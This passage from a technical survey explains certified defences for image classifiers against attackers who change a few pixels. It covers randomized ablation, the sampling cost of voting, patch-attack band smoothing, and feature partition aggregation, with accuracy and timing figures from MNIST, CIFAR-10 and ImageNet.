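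$$p_y - \Delta > \min_{1 \le t \le m} \frac{P_t + \Delta}{t}.$$

To push $y$ out of the top three, the attacker has to lift three rivals above it, and those rivals must share the votes that the attack can change. Suppose $y$ has 40% of the votes and three rivals have 20% each. Then $y$ is certain to stay first if $\Delta$ is below 10%, and to stay in the top three if $\Delta$ is below 15%. With 45 of 784 pixels kept, $y$ is certain to stay first after one pixel changes and in the top three after two change. On ImageNet with five changed pixels, certified accuracy was 60.8% for the top label and 69.2% for the top three. For $m > 1$ the result is almost tight, meaning that no proof from the same information can add more than one pixel to the radius.

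### Where the MNIST median of 10 comes from

When Hammoudeh and Lowd switched from the original condition to Jia and colleagues' version, ablation's best median certified radius on MNIST rose from 8 pixels to 10. The rounding step in Jia and colleagues' formula is far too small to explain this increase. Newer training or a larger sample probably doesn't explain it either, because both medians come from Hammoudeh and Lowd's own experiments.

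The gain comes from estimating the runner-up's share of the votes instead of assuming it gets every vote the winner doesn't. Jia and colleagues bound every label's share simultaneously, dividing the permitted failure probability equally among the labels. They tested these bounds and the rounding separately on CIFAR-10 at $k = 50$. The simultaneous bounds raised certified accuracy from 70.4% to 74.6% at one pixel and from 61.0% to 63.6% at five. Adding the rounding changed none of the figures.

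The choice of $k$ may contribute indirectly, because each MNIST median is the best over several values of $k$, and the two versions may reach their best medians at different values.

### A cheaper calculation and separate flip rates

Lee and colleagues' calculation was slow for large images. They grouped views by their distances from both $x$ and $x'$, which can produce up to $(d+1)^2$ regions. The probabilities were too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so the program used exact arithmetic with very large integers. For ImageNet-size images, the calculation took about four days for each combination of $\kappa$ and $r$, but the result could be reused for every image and model.

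Bojchevski and colleagues removed the dependence on image size by considering only the changed pixels, since the others cancel. In the three-pixel example, Lee and colleagues' grouping produces six regions where three are enough. In general, a black-and-white image needs $r + 1$ regions and an image with more levels needs $2r + 1$. On ImageNet, this cut the calculation from four days to 2.5 milliseconds, with the same certified accuracies. These times exclude drawing and classifying the random views, which takes as long as before.

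They also introduced separate flip rates for zeros and ones. Many kinds of data are mostly zeros, so with a single rate the false ones can outnumber the real ones. In an image of a digit with 100 white pixels (ones) and 684 black pixels (zeros), flipping every pixel with probability 0.2 removes about 20 white pixels and adds about 137 false ones. Lowering the rate for black pixels to 0.1 halves the number of false white pixels.

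The lower rate raises the share of votes the proof needs. With a rate of 0.2 for both colours, certifying one changed pixel takes 87.5% of the votes, whichever way the pixel changes. With rates of 0.1 for black and 0.2 for white, it takes 88.9% if the attacker turns a white pixel black and 93.8% if the attacker turns a black pixel white. The cleaner views have to gain enough extra votes to offset this increase.

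On black-and-white MNIST, Bojchevski and colleagues found that these rates certified many more images against the removal of white pixels and about as many against their addition. This helps little against the attacker considered here, who can change pixels in either direction, because a certificate for any $r$ pixels has to cover $r$ additions and so can be no stronger than the weaker of the two guarantees. The benefit is clearer on sparser data. For the attributes of nodes in a graph, flip rates of 0.01 for zeros and 0.8 for ones gave average certified radii of 12.65 deletions and 4.94 additions. A common rate of 0.1 gave 2.03 for each, and ablation with a fifth of the entries kept gave 2.01.

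### Noise on a marked subset of pixels

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) combines noise with ablation. It selects each pixel with probability $\pi$, adds noise only to the selected pixels, and marks them in an extra input channel. The base classifier therefore receives the locations of the unreliable pixels, as it does with ablation, but also receives their noisy values.

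The proof has two levels. With probability $\pi^r$, the random selection includes all $r$ changed pixels, so noise covers every one of them. Otherwise the view shows at least one changed pixel without noise, and the proof writes off the vote. If $\Delta = 1 - \pi^r$ and the correct label has a vote share of $p$, then at least

$$(1-\Delta)\,\rho\!\left(\frac{p-\Delta}{1-\Delta}\right)$$

remains after the attack. Here $\rho(s)$ is the worst-case share that survives the noise itself, starting from a share of $s$. If the noise erases a pixel completely, $\rho(s) = s$ and the expression becomes $p - \Delta$, as for ablation.

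For any other noise, $\rho(s)$ is at most $s$. With the same vote share and $\pi$, adding noise to the selected pixels therefore never certifies more than hiding them. Adding noise can help only if the extra detail it leaves visible to the base classifier raises the vote share. This works best when the attacker's changes are small enough for moderate noise to mask them.

Scholten and colleagues tested this case on images. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change three pixels, with a total change of at most 0.35 in Euclidean length. Their method gave better combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy than either Gaussian noise or ablation alone. However, changing a single channel from 0 to 1 has a length of 1, so these certificates do not cover pixels that take arbitrary values.

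### What a larger radius requires

Once the views and the vote shares are fixed, refining the formula cannot increase the radius. More samples help only until the estimates match the true shares. A better base classifier can raise the true shares, but with ablation the ceiling still applies.

Each tightness result applies to only one way of randomising the input, so a different distribution of views changes the limit. Random replacement removes ablation's ceiling but makes the base classifier's task harder. Noise on marked pixels falls between the two.

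The third option is to use knowledge of the model. Lee and colleagues' exhaustive search on black-and-white MNIST images shows how much robustness a black-box proof can miss without it. Their classifier withstood every one-pixel change on 95.4% of the images, and the certificate covered 92.1%. For two pixels the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%. The certificate is tight over all possible classifiers, but about 15% of the images withstand every two-pixel change with this classifier and are not certified.

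Using even a small fact about the model can recover much of the loss. Adding Gaussian noise to a black-and-white image and then rounding each pixel back to black or white amounts to flipping pixels at random. Lee and colleagues certified the same MNIST network with and without using the fact that it rounds its input. At four changed pixels, certified accuracy was 52.4% when they used this fact and 11.9% when they didn't. They use more of the model's structure with decision trees, which allow an exact search for the worst attack. Pal and colleagues object that voting methods also ignore where the data lie, and they design their classifier around the location of the data instead.

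## What the vote costs

Pal and colleagues also criticize voting as "combinatorial and expensive", which they attribute to a blow-up in the number of pixel subsets as the attacker gains pixels. This criticism groups together problems of very different sizes. Nobody can count the vote over every subset, but a program can estimate it from a sample whose size does not depend on the number of subsets. Ordinary predictions also need a vote, though a smaller one. A classifier that sees only a few pixels at a time also makes more mistakes, and more computing does not fix that.

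### Counting and sampling

When the base classifier sees 45 of an image's 784 pixels, the number of possible views is

$$\binom{784}{45} \approx 4 \times 10^{73}.$$

A computer that classified a trillion views a second would need about $10^{54}$ years for one image.

Levine and Feizi avoided the full count by using a two-batch sampling procedure from Cohen and colleagues. They drew 1,000 views in the first batch to pick the leading label and 10,000 in the second to bound its vote share. Cohen and colleagues drew 100 and 100,000. If the label picked from the first batch is wrong, the second batch will almost always put its share below one half. The program then issues no certificate, so a wrong pick wastes computation but rarely produces a false certificate.

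The bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians have used since 1934. Suppose $v$ of $n$ views vote for the label. The lower bound is the smallest share at which a count of $v$ or more would still have a probability above $\alpha$:

$$\underline{p} = \inf\{p : \Pr[\text{Binomial}(n, p) \ge v] > \alpha\}.$$

The calculation uses the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation, so it is valid for any $n$. If all $n$ views agree, it simplifies to $\underline{p} = \alpha^{1/n}$.

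The number of possible views appears nowhere in the formula. An opinion poll works the same way: a thousand randomly chosen people give about the same margin of error in a large country as in a small one. What matters is $n$, $\alpha$ and the share itself. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives the typical width of the interval as proportional to

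$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\log(1/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many views, but a stricter $\alpha$ widens the interval only modestly. For example, when Jia and colleagues divide $\alpha = 0.001$ among 1,000 labels, each label's share is one in a million, and the interval becomes about 1.4 times as wide.

The table uses the formula with $k = 45$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. The radius is the largest $r$ for which the bound exceeds $0.5 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the share of views that $r$ changed pixels can affect.

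| Views in the second batch | Bound if 90% agree | Certified radius | Bound if all agree | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.5% | 5 | 93.3% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 86.7% | 7 | 99.3% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 89.0% | 8 | 99.93% | 11 |
| 100,000 | 89.7% | 8 | 99.99% | 11 |

For an image on which 90% of the views agree, going from 100 views to 10,000 raises the number of certified pixels from five to eight. Another 90,000 views add none, because a ninth pixel needs a share of 91.4% and the bound cannot exceed 90%. For a unanimous image, 348 views are enough to reach the ceiling of 11 pixels. Gaussian smoothing has no such ceiling, and Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of four times the noise level takes about 100,000 views even when every view agrees. The customary 100,000 views are therefore much more useful with Gaussian noise than with ablation.

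This fits Levine and Feizi's finding that their median radii were the same with 10,000 views at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 100,000 at $\alpha = 0.001$. More views raise the bound and a smaller $\alpha$ lowers it, so the finding alone does not isolate the effect of the number of views, but the formula does. For an image with 90% agreement, the bound rises from 89.5% to 89.7%. An image gains a pixel of certified radius only if its vote share falls in a similarly narrow window above a threshold, and near the MNIST median the thresholds are 3.6 percentage points apart.

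Images whose true vote share is close to a threshold need the most views. Certifying eight pixels requires a true share above 87.8%. At $\alpha = 0.001$, an image with a share of 89% needs roughly 7,000 views to clear that threshold, and one with 87.9% needs about 1.4 million. Consistent with this, Jia and colleagues found in their ablation experiments that more views could raise certified accuracy, while changes in $\alpha$ made a negligible difference once it was small.

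Pal and colleagues are right that there are too many subsets for an exact count, which makes the certificates probabilistic. But the certificates do not require exponential computation. Protecting against more changed pixels requires a smaller $k$, which even reduces the number of possible subsets. At $k = 20$ there are about $10^{39}$ instead of $10^{73}$, and the sample can stay the same size. Voting still multiplies the computation by a large constant factor, because it takes thousands of network passes where an ordinary classifier needs one.

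### Seconds per image

Hammoudeh and Lowd measured this factor by timing two methods on a desktop computer with one NVIDIA 3090 graphics card. They compared Jia and colleagues' version of ablation, with 100,000 views, to a partition ensemble, in which each of $T$ models votes once based on its own group of pixels.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.68 s | 5.4 s |
| Partition ensemble | 2.9 ms ($T = 60$) | 7.3 ms ($T = 115$) |
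| Ratio reported | 235 | 743 |

A delay of under a second is tolerable for a single MNIST digit, but processing a test set of 10,000 images takes nearly two hours for MNIST and 15 hours for CIFAR-10. Searching for the best $k$ means repeating this work for each value tried. The ensemble would process the same test sets in about 29 seconds for MNIST and 73 seconds for CIFAR-10.

These time ratios depend on using 100,000 views. If time is proportional to the number of views, using 10,000 would lower the ratio to about 23 on MNIST and 74 on CIFAR-10. The two methods also use different networks. On MNIST, ablation used 1,667 times as many passes but only 235 times as much time, so each pass was about seven times as fast. This may be partly because a graphics card processes a large batch through one network more efficiently than single images through sixty networks.

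Larger networks take longer. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, on an older graphics card. They used views with Gaussian noise rather than ablation, but both methods spend nearly all their time running the network, so ablation should take about as long with the same networks.

But the ensemble takes longer to train than ablation, because it trains $T$ networks instead of one. At the sizes in the table, Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensembles took about ten times as long. With 25 models, they took twice as long on CIFAR-10 and four times as long on MNIST. The models are independent, though, so several machines can train them in parallel.

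### Predictions and abstentions

A program that only predicts needs far fewer views, because it must identify the leading label but not estimate the size of its lead. It abstains if a binomial test cannot rule out an even split between the top two labels. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and two labels sharing all the votes, the leader needs at least 67 votes out of 100, about 55% of 1,000 or about 52% of 10,000 to avoid abstention.

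In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments with Gaussian noise, a prediction from 100 views took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. Using fewer views increased abstentions, from 1% of images with 10,000 views to 4% with 1,000 and 12% with 100. Abstentions also become more common when the base classifier is given fewer pixels. In Levine and Feizi's MNIST experiments, they rose from 0.45% at $k = 45$ to 5.65% at $k = 5$, where the votes are more evenly split.

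The deployed program can still abstain on a certified image, because the certificate covers the ideal vote over all views, not the sample of views the program draws. On an attacked image within the radius, the program may return the correct label or abstain, and it returns a different label with probability at most $\alpha$. If the attacker lowers the correct label's share of the ideal vote to 50.1%, a run with 10,000 views will almost always abstain.

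To limit abstentions under Gaussian smoothing, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying that the leading label stays ahead by some margin. The same idea works for ablation. If the certificate had to guarantee 55% of the votes after the attack instead of just over 50%, a program drawing 10,000 views would practically never abstain on a certified image. At $k = 45$, an image on which the correct label's true share is 90% would have a radius of 7 pixels instead of 8, and the largest possible radius would fall from 11 to 10. Published certified radii generally omit this margin, so they protect against wrong answers better than against abstentions.

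Adding more views recovers little of the accuracy lost to voting. A plain network labels 99.1% of MNIST images correctly and the ablation classifier 96.7%. Abstentions account for at most 0.45 points of that 2.4-point gap. On ImageNet with 1,000 pixels kept, the classifier did not abstain on any of the 400 test images, yet it was about 15 points less accurate than an ordinary network. The loss comes from the pixels each view hides, so only a better base classifier or a larger $k$ would reduce it.

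### Drawing fewer views

A fixed sample of 100,000 views is wasteful for most images. In Voráček's example, a label has a true share of 50% and the threshold is 40%. With 1,000 views, the chance of putting the label on the wrong side of the threshold is about two in a billion.

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for only one look at the data, so it can't be used to save computation by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. A program that checks the interval after every view and stops at the first favourable one has many chances to stop on a wrong answer, and its real error rate exceeds $\alpha$.

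*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) deals with this by sampling in stages. The user fixes a target radius, and the program tries to certify it with a small batch of views. If that fails, the program moves on to a much larger batch, unless an upper bound on the share shows that more views would not help. In the version Voráček tested, the batches contained 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 views, and each stage used a quarter of $\alpha$. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) instead uses a small first batch to choose the smallest sample that keeps the expected loss in certification below a limit set by the user.

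Voráček replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every view and keeps the probability that any of them is wrong below $\alpha$. One way to build it is through imaginary bets. For each candidate share $p$, the program plays a game that would be fair if $p$ were the true share:

1. Start with one unit of money and split it between "the next view votes for the label" and "it does not", in proportion to a running estimate of the share.
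2. If the view votes for the label, multiply the money on that outcome by $1/p$. If not, multiply the money on the other outcome by $1/(1-p)$.
3. If the total ever reaches $1/\alpha$, rule out $p$.

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one unit into $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, so the program can stop at any time. It also does not have to play infinitely many games, because the bets do not depend on $p$ and the shares it has not ruled out form an interval.

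On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, this method decided whether an image was robust at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 after 531 views on average, compared with 1,976 for the staged scheme. At a radius of 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. The times fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds at radius 0.5 and from 0.30 to 0.17 seconds at radius 2.

Voráček presents the method as a drop-in replacement wherever smoothing relies on sampling, and it does not depend on the type of noise. With ablation at $k = 45$, the betting rule would certify eight pixels after 75 unanimous views at $\alpha = 0.001$. Ablation also suits early stopping because only eleven thresholds matter. To find an image's radius, the program can sample until the interval lies between two neighbouring thresholds, with a cap on samples for images very close to a threshold. Voráček's other improvement, a slightly randomised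 version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, would help ablation less because it makes the most difference when nearly all views agree, where ablation's ceiling already limits the radius.

Some recent methods try to avoid most of the sampling. Incremental certification reuses information across related classifiers. Voráček describes a 2024 version that certifies a faster-to-certify auxiliary network and transfers the result to the original. *RRISE* (2026) notes that such methods still run the network on noisy images at test time, and proposes a learned estimate of the radius instead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network by a linear function near the image and computes how noise passes through it. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A linear approximation around the full image seems a poor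 fit for ablation, because the ablated views hide 94% of an MNIST digit.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* cuts the certification step the most, to one network pass, but it also weakens the guarantee. The method tunes a one-pass test on a set of unlabelled images so that, on average over future images, the test approves at most a chosen fraction whose label an attack has changed. On ImageNet, with Gaussian noise and a small $\ell_2$ radius, ordinary smoothing used 1,950 views for the certificate and approved 70.1% of images, while the one-pass test approved 56.1%. Both methods also used 50 views to pick the label, so the total number of views fell by a factor of 39. If the program runs the full procedure whenever the one-pass test does not approve an image, it approves 72.4% of images but is only about 2.4 times as fast as ordinary smoothing. In both modes the guarantee holds on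 average, not for any particular image.

These speed-ups were measured for $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ changes. For few-pixel certificates, the tested options are more modest. Levine and Feizi experimented with different sample sizes, as did Jia and colleagues, who also obtained sharper bounds from the same number of views. Hammoudeh and Lowd's partition ensemble doesn't use sampling. Of the speed-ups untested for few-pixel certificates, early stopping looks the easiest to carry over, since it changes only when the program stops drawing views.

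### Exact votes against a single patch

Sampling becomes unnecessary when the attacker's pixels must be close together. In a patch attack, the attacker can set every pixel inside one small square to any value and put the square anywhere in the image, like a sticker on a road sign. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) replaces the random sets of pixels with contiguous pieces of the image. Each view shows either one square block or one band of neighbouring columns, wrapping around at the edge.

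An MNIST image has only 784 blocks, one per pixel, and only 28 bands, so the program can run the base classifier on every block or band and count the votes exactly. The certificate is then deterministic and needs no margin for estimation error. Exact counting also lets the base classifier abstain when a band contains nothing useful, which substantially improved the MNIST certificates.

The proof again counts the views that the attacker can reach. A patch $m$ pixels wide touches $m + s - 1$ bands of width $s$. On MNIST, a $5 \times 5$ patch touches 6 of the 28 bands of width 2, or 21%. In each of those 6 bands, the attacker can switch one vote from the leading class to a rival, so a lead of more than 12 votes is safe. Each band shows 56 pixels. If each view showed 56 randomly scattered pixels instead, about 85% of views would contain part of the patch, and ablation could certify nothing.

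On CIFAR-10, the band method certified 57.6% of images against a $5 \times 5$ patch, with 83.8% accuracy on unaltered images. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison, ablation with Jia and colleagues' bounds certified 36.4% against the same patch.

The band method loses its advantage when the patch has an unfavourable shape. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested rectangles of 24 pixels, from $1 \times 24$ to $24 \times 1$. The band method's certified accuracy ranged from 72.7% for the most favourable shape to 0% for the least. A vertical line crosses few column bands, but a horizontal line of 24 pixels crosses most of the 32 columns in a CIFAR-10 image. Ablation certified 37.3% for every shape because its proof does not depend on shape. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises a similar concern about medical images, where artefacts may be irregular or spread over several regions.

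Scattered pixels are even worse for the bands. The program could still count all 28 votes exactly, but five pixels in well-separated columns touch 10 bands of width 2, more than the whole 25-pixel patch does. Seven such pixels touch half the bands, which could turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. Smaller or differently shaped views would change these numbers, but with any fixed collection of overlapping views, certifying the vote requires finding the $r$ pixels that do the most damage. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that finding the best certificate for overlapping groups is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Ablation avoids this search only because it uses every subset of $k$ pixels, so any $r$ pixels affect the same share of views. If no two views share a pixel, $r$ changed pixels can affect at most $r$ votes, and the program can count the whole vote with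 one pass per view.

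## Voting over fixed, non-overlapping groups of pixels

Hammoudeh and Lowd build a partition ensemble, which they call feature partition aggregation (FPA), by dividing an image's pixels into $T$ groups and training a separate model on each. Each model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. Every pixel is in exactly one group, so changing one pixel can change at most one vote.

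The groups are the same for every training and test image. On MNIST with $T = 60$, four models get 14 pixels each and the other 56 get 13. Each network still receives a $28 \times 28$ image, but every pixel outside its group is set to 0. The network doesn't need the special encoding that ablation uses for missing pixels, because the same pixels are missing from every image.

FPA adapts deep partition aggregation, a 2021 defence by Levine and Feizi against tampering with training data. That method divides the training images among the models. FPA instead trains every model on all the images and divides the pixels among the models.

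### Half the vote gap

Let $c_y$ be the number of votes for label $y$. In the worst case, each changed pixel takes one vote from the winner $y$ and gives it to the runner-up $z$, which reduces the lead by two. Ties go to the label with the smaller number. The certified radius is therefore

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{c_y - c_z - \mathbb{1}[z < y]}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[z < y]$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

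Suppose 40 of 60 models vote for "3", eight vote for "5" and the other 12 vote for other digits. If an attacker switches 16 votes from "3" to "5", the count is 24 to 24, and "3" wins the tie. A seventeenth switch would make it 23 to 25, so the radius is 16. If "5" had the 40 votes and "3" had the eight, "3" would still win the tie, so the radius would be 15. The tie rule affects the radius only when the two counts differ by an even number.

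The formula matches the two-label condition for ablation, in which the lead must exceed twice the share of votes the attacker can affect. Here that share is $r/T$. The count is exact, so the certificate is deterministic. If a changed pixel can always switch its model's vote to any label, no larger radius is possible.

When each vote uses the same number of pixels, an attacker can affect a larger share of the votes in FPA than in ablation. With 13 visible pixels on MNIST, 30 changed pixels appear in about 40% of ablation's random views, because some views contain several of them. In FPA, an attacker who knows the groups can change one pixel in each of 30 groups and affect 30 of the 60 models, or 50%. FPA's models have to vote more accurately to make up for this.

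### More models, fewer pixels each

The radius can never exceed $T/2$, even if the vote is unanimous. Adding models raises this ceiling but leaves each model with fewer pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the effect on MNIST:

| Models $T$ | Pixels per model | Largest possible radius | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 157 | 2 | 99.5% | 2 |
| 10 | 78 | 5 | 98.6% | 4 |
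| 25 | 31 | 12 | 95.8% | 9 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 89.4% | 9 |
| 60 | 13 | 30 | 83.5% | 9 |
| 80 | 10 | 40 | 71.3% | 6 |
| 105 | 7 | 52 | 62.5% | 4 |
| 150 | 5 | 75 | 52.5% | 0 |

With five models, at least half the images get a correct and unanimous vote, but even a unanimous vote certifies robustness to only two changed pixels. With 150 models, the maximum rises to 75 pixels, but each model sees only five pixels and is often wrong.

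The median radius is 9 at both $T = 25$ and $T = 60$, so the median lead is between 18 and 20 votes at both settings. That is at least 72% of the votes when there are 25 models but at most a third when there are 60. The 35 extra votes add almost nothing to the typical lead because models given 13 pixels each make many more mistakes than models given 31.

As with $k$ in ablation, the best $T$ depends on how many pixels the attacker can change. Hammoudeh and Lowd list certified accuracies for ten ensemble sizes. Of these, 10 models did best against four changed pixels, with 87.2% certified accuracy, 25 models did best against eight, with 66.4%, and 60 models did best against twelve, with 39.1%.

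### A run-off between the top two labels

A vote for any label other than the top two does nothing for the winner's lead over the runner-up. But a model that votes for "7" may still give "3" a much higher score than "5", which is useful information if those are the two leading labels. Rezaei and colleagues used such scores in a 2023 voting rule for ensembles that split the training examples, and Hammoudeh and Lowd apply it to FPA:

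1. Each model votes for its highest-scoring label, and the two labels with the most votes go through.
2. Each model votes for whichever of these two labels it scores higher, and the label with more votes wins.

Ties again go to the smaller label. The rule uses the same trained models, so it requires no retraining.

Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate it with four models and three labels:

| Model | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Round-one vote | Round-two vote |
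|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In round one, label 0 gets two votes and labels 1 and 2 get one each. Without a run-off, the certified radius is 0, because switching model B's vote to label 1 would make label 1 win by two votes to one.

The same attack fails with a run-off. Label 0 ties with label 2 for second place in round one and goes through because its number is smaller. In round two, models A and C vote for label 0 and models B and D vote for label 1, and label 0 wins this tie for the same reason. No other single change defeats label 0, so the radius rises from 0 to 1.

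#### Two ways to lose

The general proof has to cover attacks on round one and attacks on round two. Let $w$ be the winner and $u$ the other label in round two. Let $G(y,z)$ be the lead of $y$ over $z$ in round one, minus one if $z$ would win a tie. Let $H(y,z)$ be the same quantity when every model picks whichever of $y$ and $z$ it scores higher.

A rival $z$ can win round two only if it gets there, which means overtaking $u$ in round one unless $z$ is $u$ itself. It must also get more votes than $w$ in round two. The same altered models may help with both tasks, so the proof takes the larger of the two requirements, not their sum. The winner is safe from this attack for up to

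$$r_1 = \min_{z \neq w} \max\left\{\left\lfloor\frac{G(u,z)}{2}\right\rfloor, \left\lfloor\frac{H(w,z)}{2}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

changed pixels.

The attacker can also keep $w$ out of round two by lifting two rivals above it. Moving a vote from $w$ to one rival reduces its lead over that rival by two and its lead over the other by one. Let $D(a,b)$ be the number of changes that $w$ is certain to survive when its round-one leads, adjusted for ties, are $a$ and $b$. Since the attacker chooses which rival receives each vote,

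$$D(a,b) = 1 + \min\{D(a-2,b-1),\; D(a-1,b-2)\}.$$

The recursion stops at $D(a,b) = 0$ when both leads are at most 1 and at least one is below 1, because one more change could then put both rivals ahead. If both leads equal 1, a single change can put only one rival ahead, so $w$ survives it.

A small dynamic program computes each value of $D$ from smaller ones, filling in a table once and reusing it for every image. It looks up $D$ for each pair of rivals, takes the smallest value as $r_2$, and certifies $\min\{r_1, r_2\}$ pixels. In the four-model example, label 0 leads each rival by one vote in round one, so $r_2 = D(1,1) = 1$. Label 0 also beats either rival by three votes to one in a direct comparison, so $r_1 = 1$.

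In the earlier vote, "3" has 40 votes, "5" has eight and 12 models choose other digits. If nine of those 12 models score "3" above "5", round two ends 49 to 11. Reversing this result takes 20 changes, so the radius against "5" rises from 16 to 19. If the 12 models had split evenly, the result would have been 46 to 14 and the radius would have stayed at 16.

On MNIST, the run-off raised certified accuracy by as much as 12.3 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 by up to 3.8. It helps most when the models are weak and scatter their votes. Accuracy on unaltered MNIST images rose only from 95.8% to 96.1% with 25 models, but from 62.5% to 74.5% with 105. These are the certified accuracies for 60 models:

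| Changed pixels | Most votes wins | Run-off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.3% | 76.6% |
| 8 | 54.7% | 63.7% |
| 12 | 39.1% | 50.5% |
| 16 | 26.3% | 37.1% |

The median radius for this ensemble rose from 9 to 12 pixels.

### Choosing the groups

The proof holds for any division of the pixels, but some divisions produce much better models. Each wrong vote for the runner-up cancels a correct one, so all the models in an ensemble need to be reasonably good. Splitting up the pixels also destroys information about how they relate. If a label depended only on whether two pixels matched, and those pixels were in different groups, no model could learn the rule.

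Hammoudeh and Lowd got their best results on images with strided groups. They number the pixels row by row and give each model every $T$-th pixel. With $T = 60$ on MNIST, a model's next pixel is two rows down and four columns to the right, wrapping around at the edge. Because neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, spreading out a model's few pixels gives it more information about the whole image. A random group may have clumps of near-duplicates, or too few pixels from the centre, where most of the digit is.

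Strided groups raised MNIST certified accuracy by up to 11.9 percentage points over random ones at $T = 25$. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain was 15.6 points with 25 models and 5.8 points with 115. The benefit shrinks as the groups get smaller, and random groups can do better. With 80 models on MNIST, random groups certified 72.2% of images against one changed pixel, while strided groups certified 68.0%.

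Striding works badly for some values of $T$. At $T = 28$, every pixel in a group comes from the same column of an MNIST image, and the columns at the edges are nearly always black. Hammoudeh and Lowd leave such values out of their table of medians. They also tried dividing the image into rectangular tiles, which did much worse than random groups. Tiles near the edge contain little of the object, and the pixels within any tile are very similar.

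#### Why overlapping groups are harder

Letting groups share pixels would give the models more combinations to learn from, but it would complicate the proof. Suppose model A uses pixels 1 and 2, model B uses pixels 2 and 3, and model C uses pixels 3 and 1. Changing one pixel can affect two models, but changing two pixels can affect three, not four. The attacker's best choice therefore depends on which models the pixels have in common.

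Computing the exact radius requires finding the smallest set of pixels that can change enough votes. This is NP-hard because it includes the partial set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together cover a required number of items.

A method that Wang and colleagues developed in 2022 for overlapping sets of training examples needs less computation and gives a lower bound. It calculates how much damage an attacker could do by changing each block of pixels alone, then adds up the $r$ largest amounts. It counts models that use several of those blocks more than once, so it overestimates the damage. The certificate is valid but may be smaller than necessary.

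Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this bound on MNIST with 750 models that each used about 31 pixels. Each pixel went to 30 models (4%), the same share as when 25 models use separate groups of pixels. The certified accuracies below are for ordinary voting without a run-off.

| Changed pixels | 25 random groups | 25 strided groups | 750 overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6% | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 84.0% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
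| 8 | 57.5% | 66.4% | 61.8% |
| 12 | 11.3% | 20.1% | 10.8% |

Overlapping groups did slightly better than strided groups against one or four changed pixels but worse against eight or twelve, and they required 30 times as many networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd suspect that the lower bound becomes looser as the number of changed pixels grows. An integer program could find the exact radius but might take much longer to run.

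### Altered training images

The certificate also covers tampering with pixels in the training images. Each model trains on its own pixels only, so changing one pixel position in every training image still affects just one model. Let $A_{\text{train}}$ be the set of positions that the attacker changes anywhere in the training set, and $A_{\text{test}}$ the set of positions changed in the test image. The prediction stays the same if

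$$|A_{\text{train}} \cup A_{\text{test}}| \le r.$$

A position that the attacker changes in both the training images and the test image counts once. The certificate covers backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training images and later uses it to trigger a mistake. On MNIST, a certificate for 12 pixels covers arbitrary changes at 12 positions in all 60,000 training images, or 720,000 pixel values. Ablation does not protect against changes to the training images, because its single network trains on every pixel position.

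Hammoudeh and Lowd have in mind data that come from many sources, such as a network of sensors. Someone who controls one sensor can falsify its readings in every training example and every later input. But if an attacker can alter many positions in even one training image, changing 60 well-chosen pixels could affect all 60 models, and the certificate would no longer apply.

The proof also requires deterministic training, so that a model trained on unchanged data comes out exactly the same. It assumes the training labels are correct, because every model uses all the labels and one false label could affect every vote.

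To cover false labels, Hammoudeh and Lowd propose dividing the training images among the models as well. Each changed pixel position or false label then affects at most one model, and the guarantee holds up to a certain total of the two. The rule for assigning images must not depend on anything the attacker can change, or one change could move an image between models and affect both. With 60 models on MNIST, each would have only about 1,000 training images. In a variant, every model gets all the images but only its own share of the labels, and it learns from the remaining images without labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove guarantees for both versions but test neither version.

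Randomised smoothing can also cover training and test data together. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that an earlier method of this kind, by Weber and colleagues (2020), certifies at most three arbitrarily changed pixels across all the data on CIFAR-10. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives a more general proof for combinations of altered training examples, labels and test inputs. Its experiments combine random subsets of the training data with added noise and limit the size of the attacker's changes, whereas FPA lets the attacker choose any pixel values.

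### The cost of training

On MNIST, Hammoudeh and Lowd needed 3,834 seconds to train 25 models and 9,669 seconds (about 2 hours 40 minutes) to train 60 on one desktop computer. Training the single ablation network took 883 seconds.

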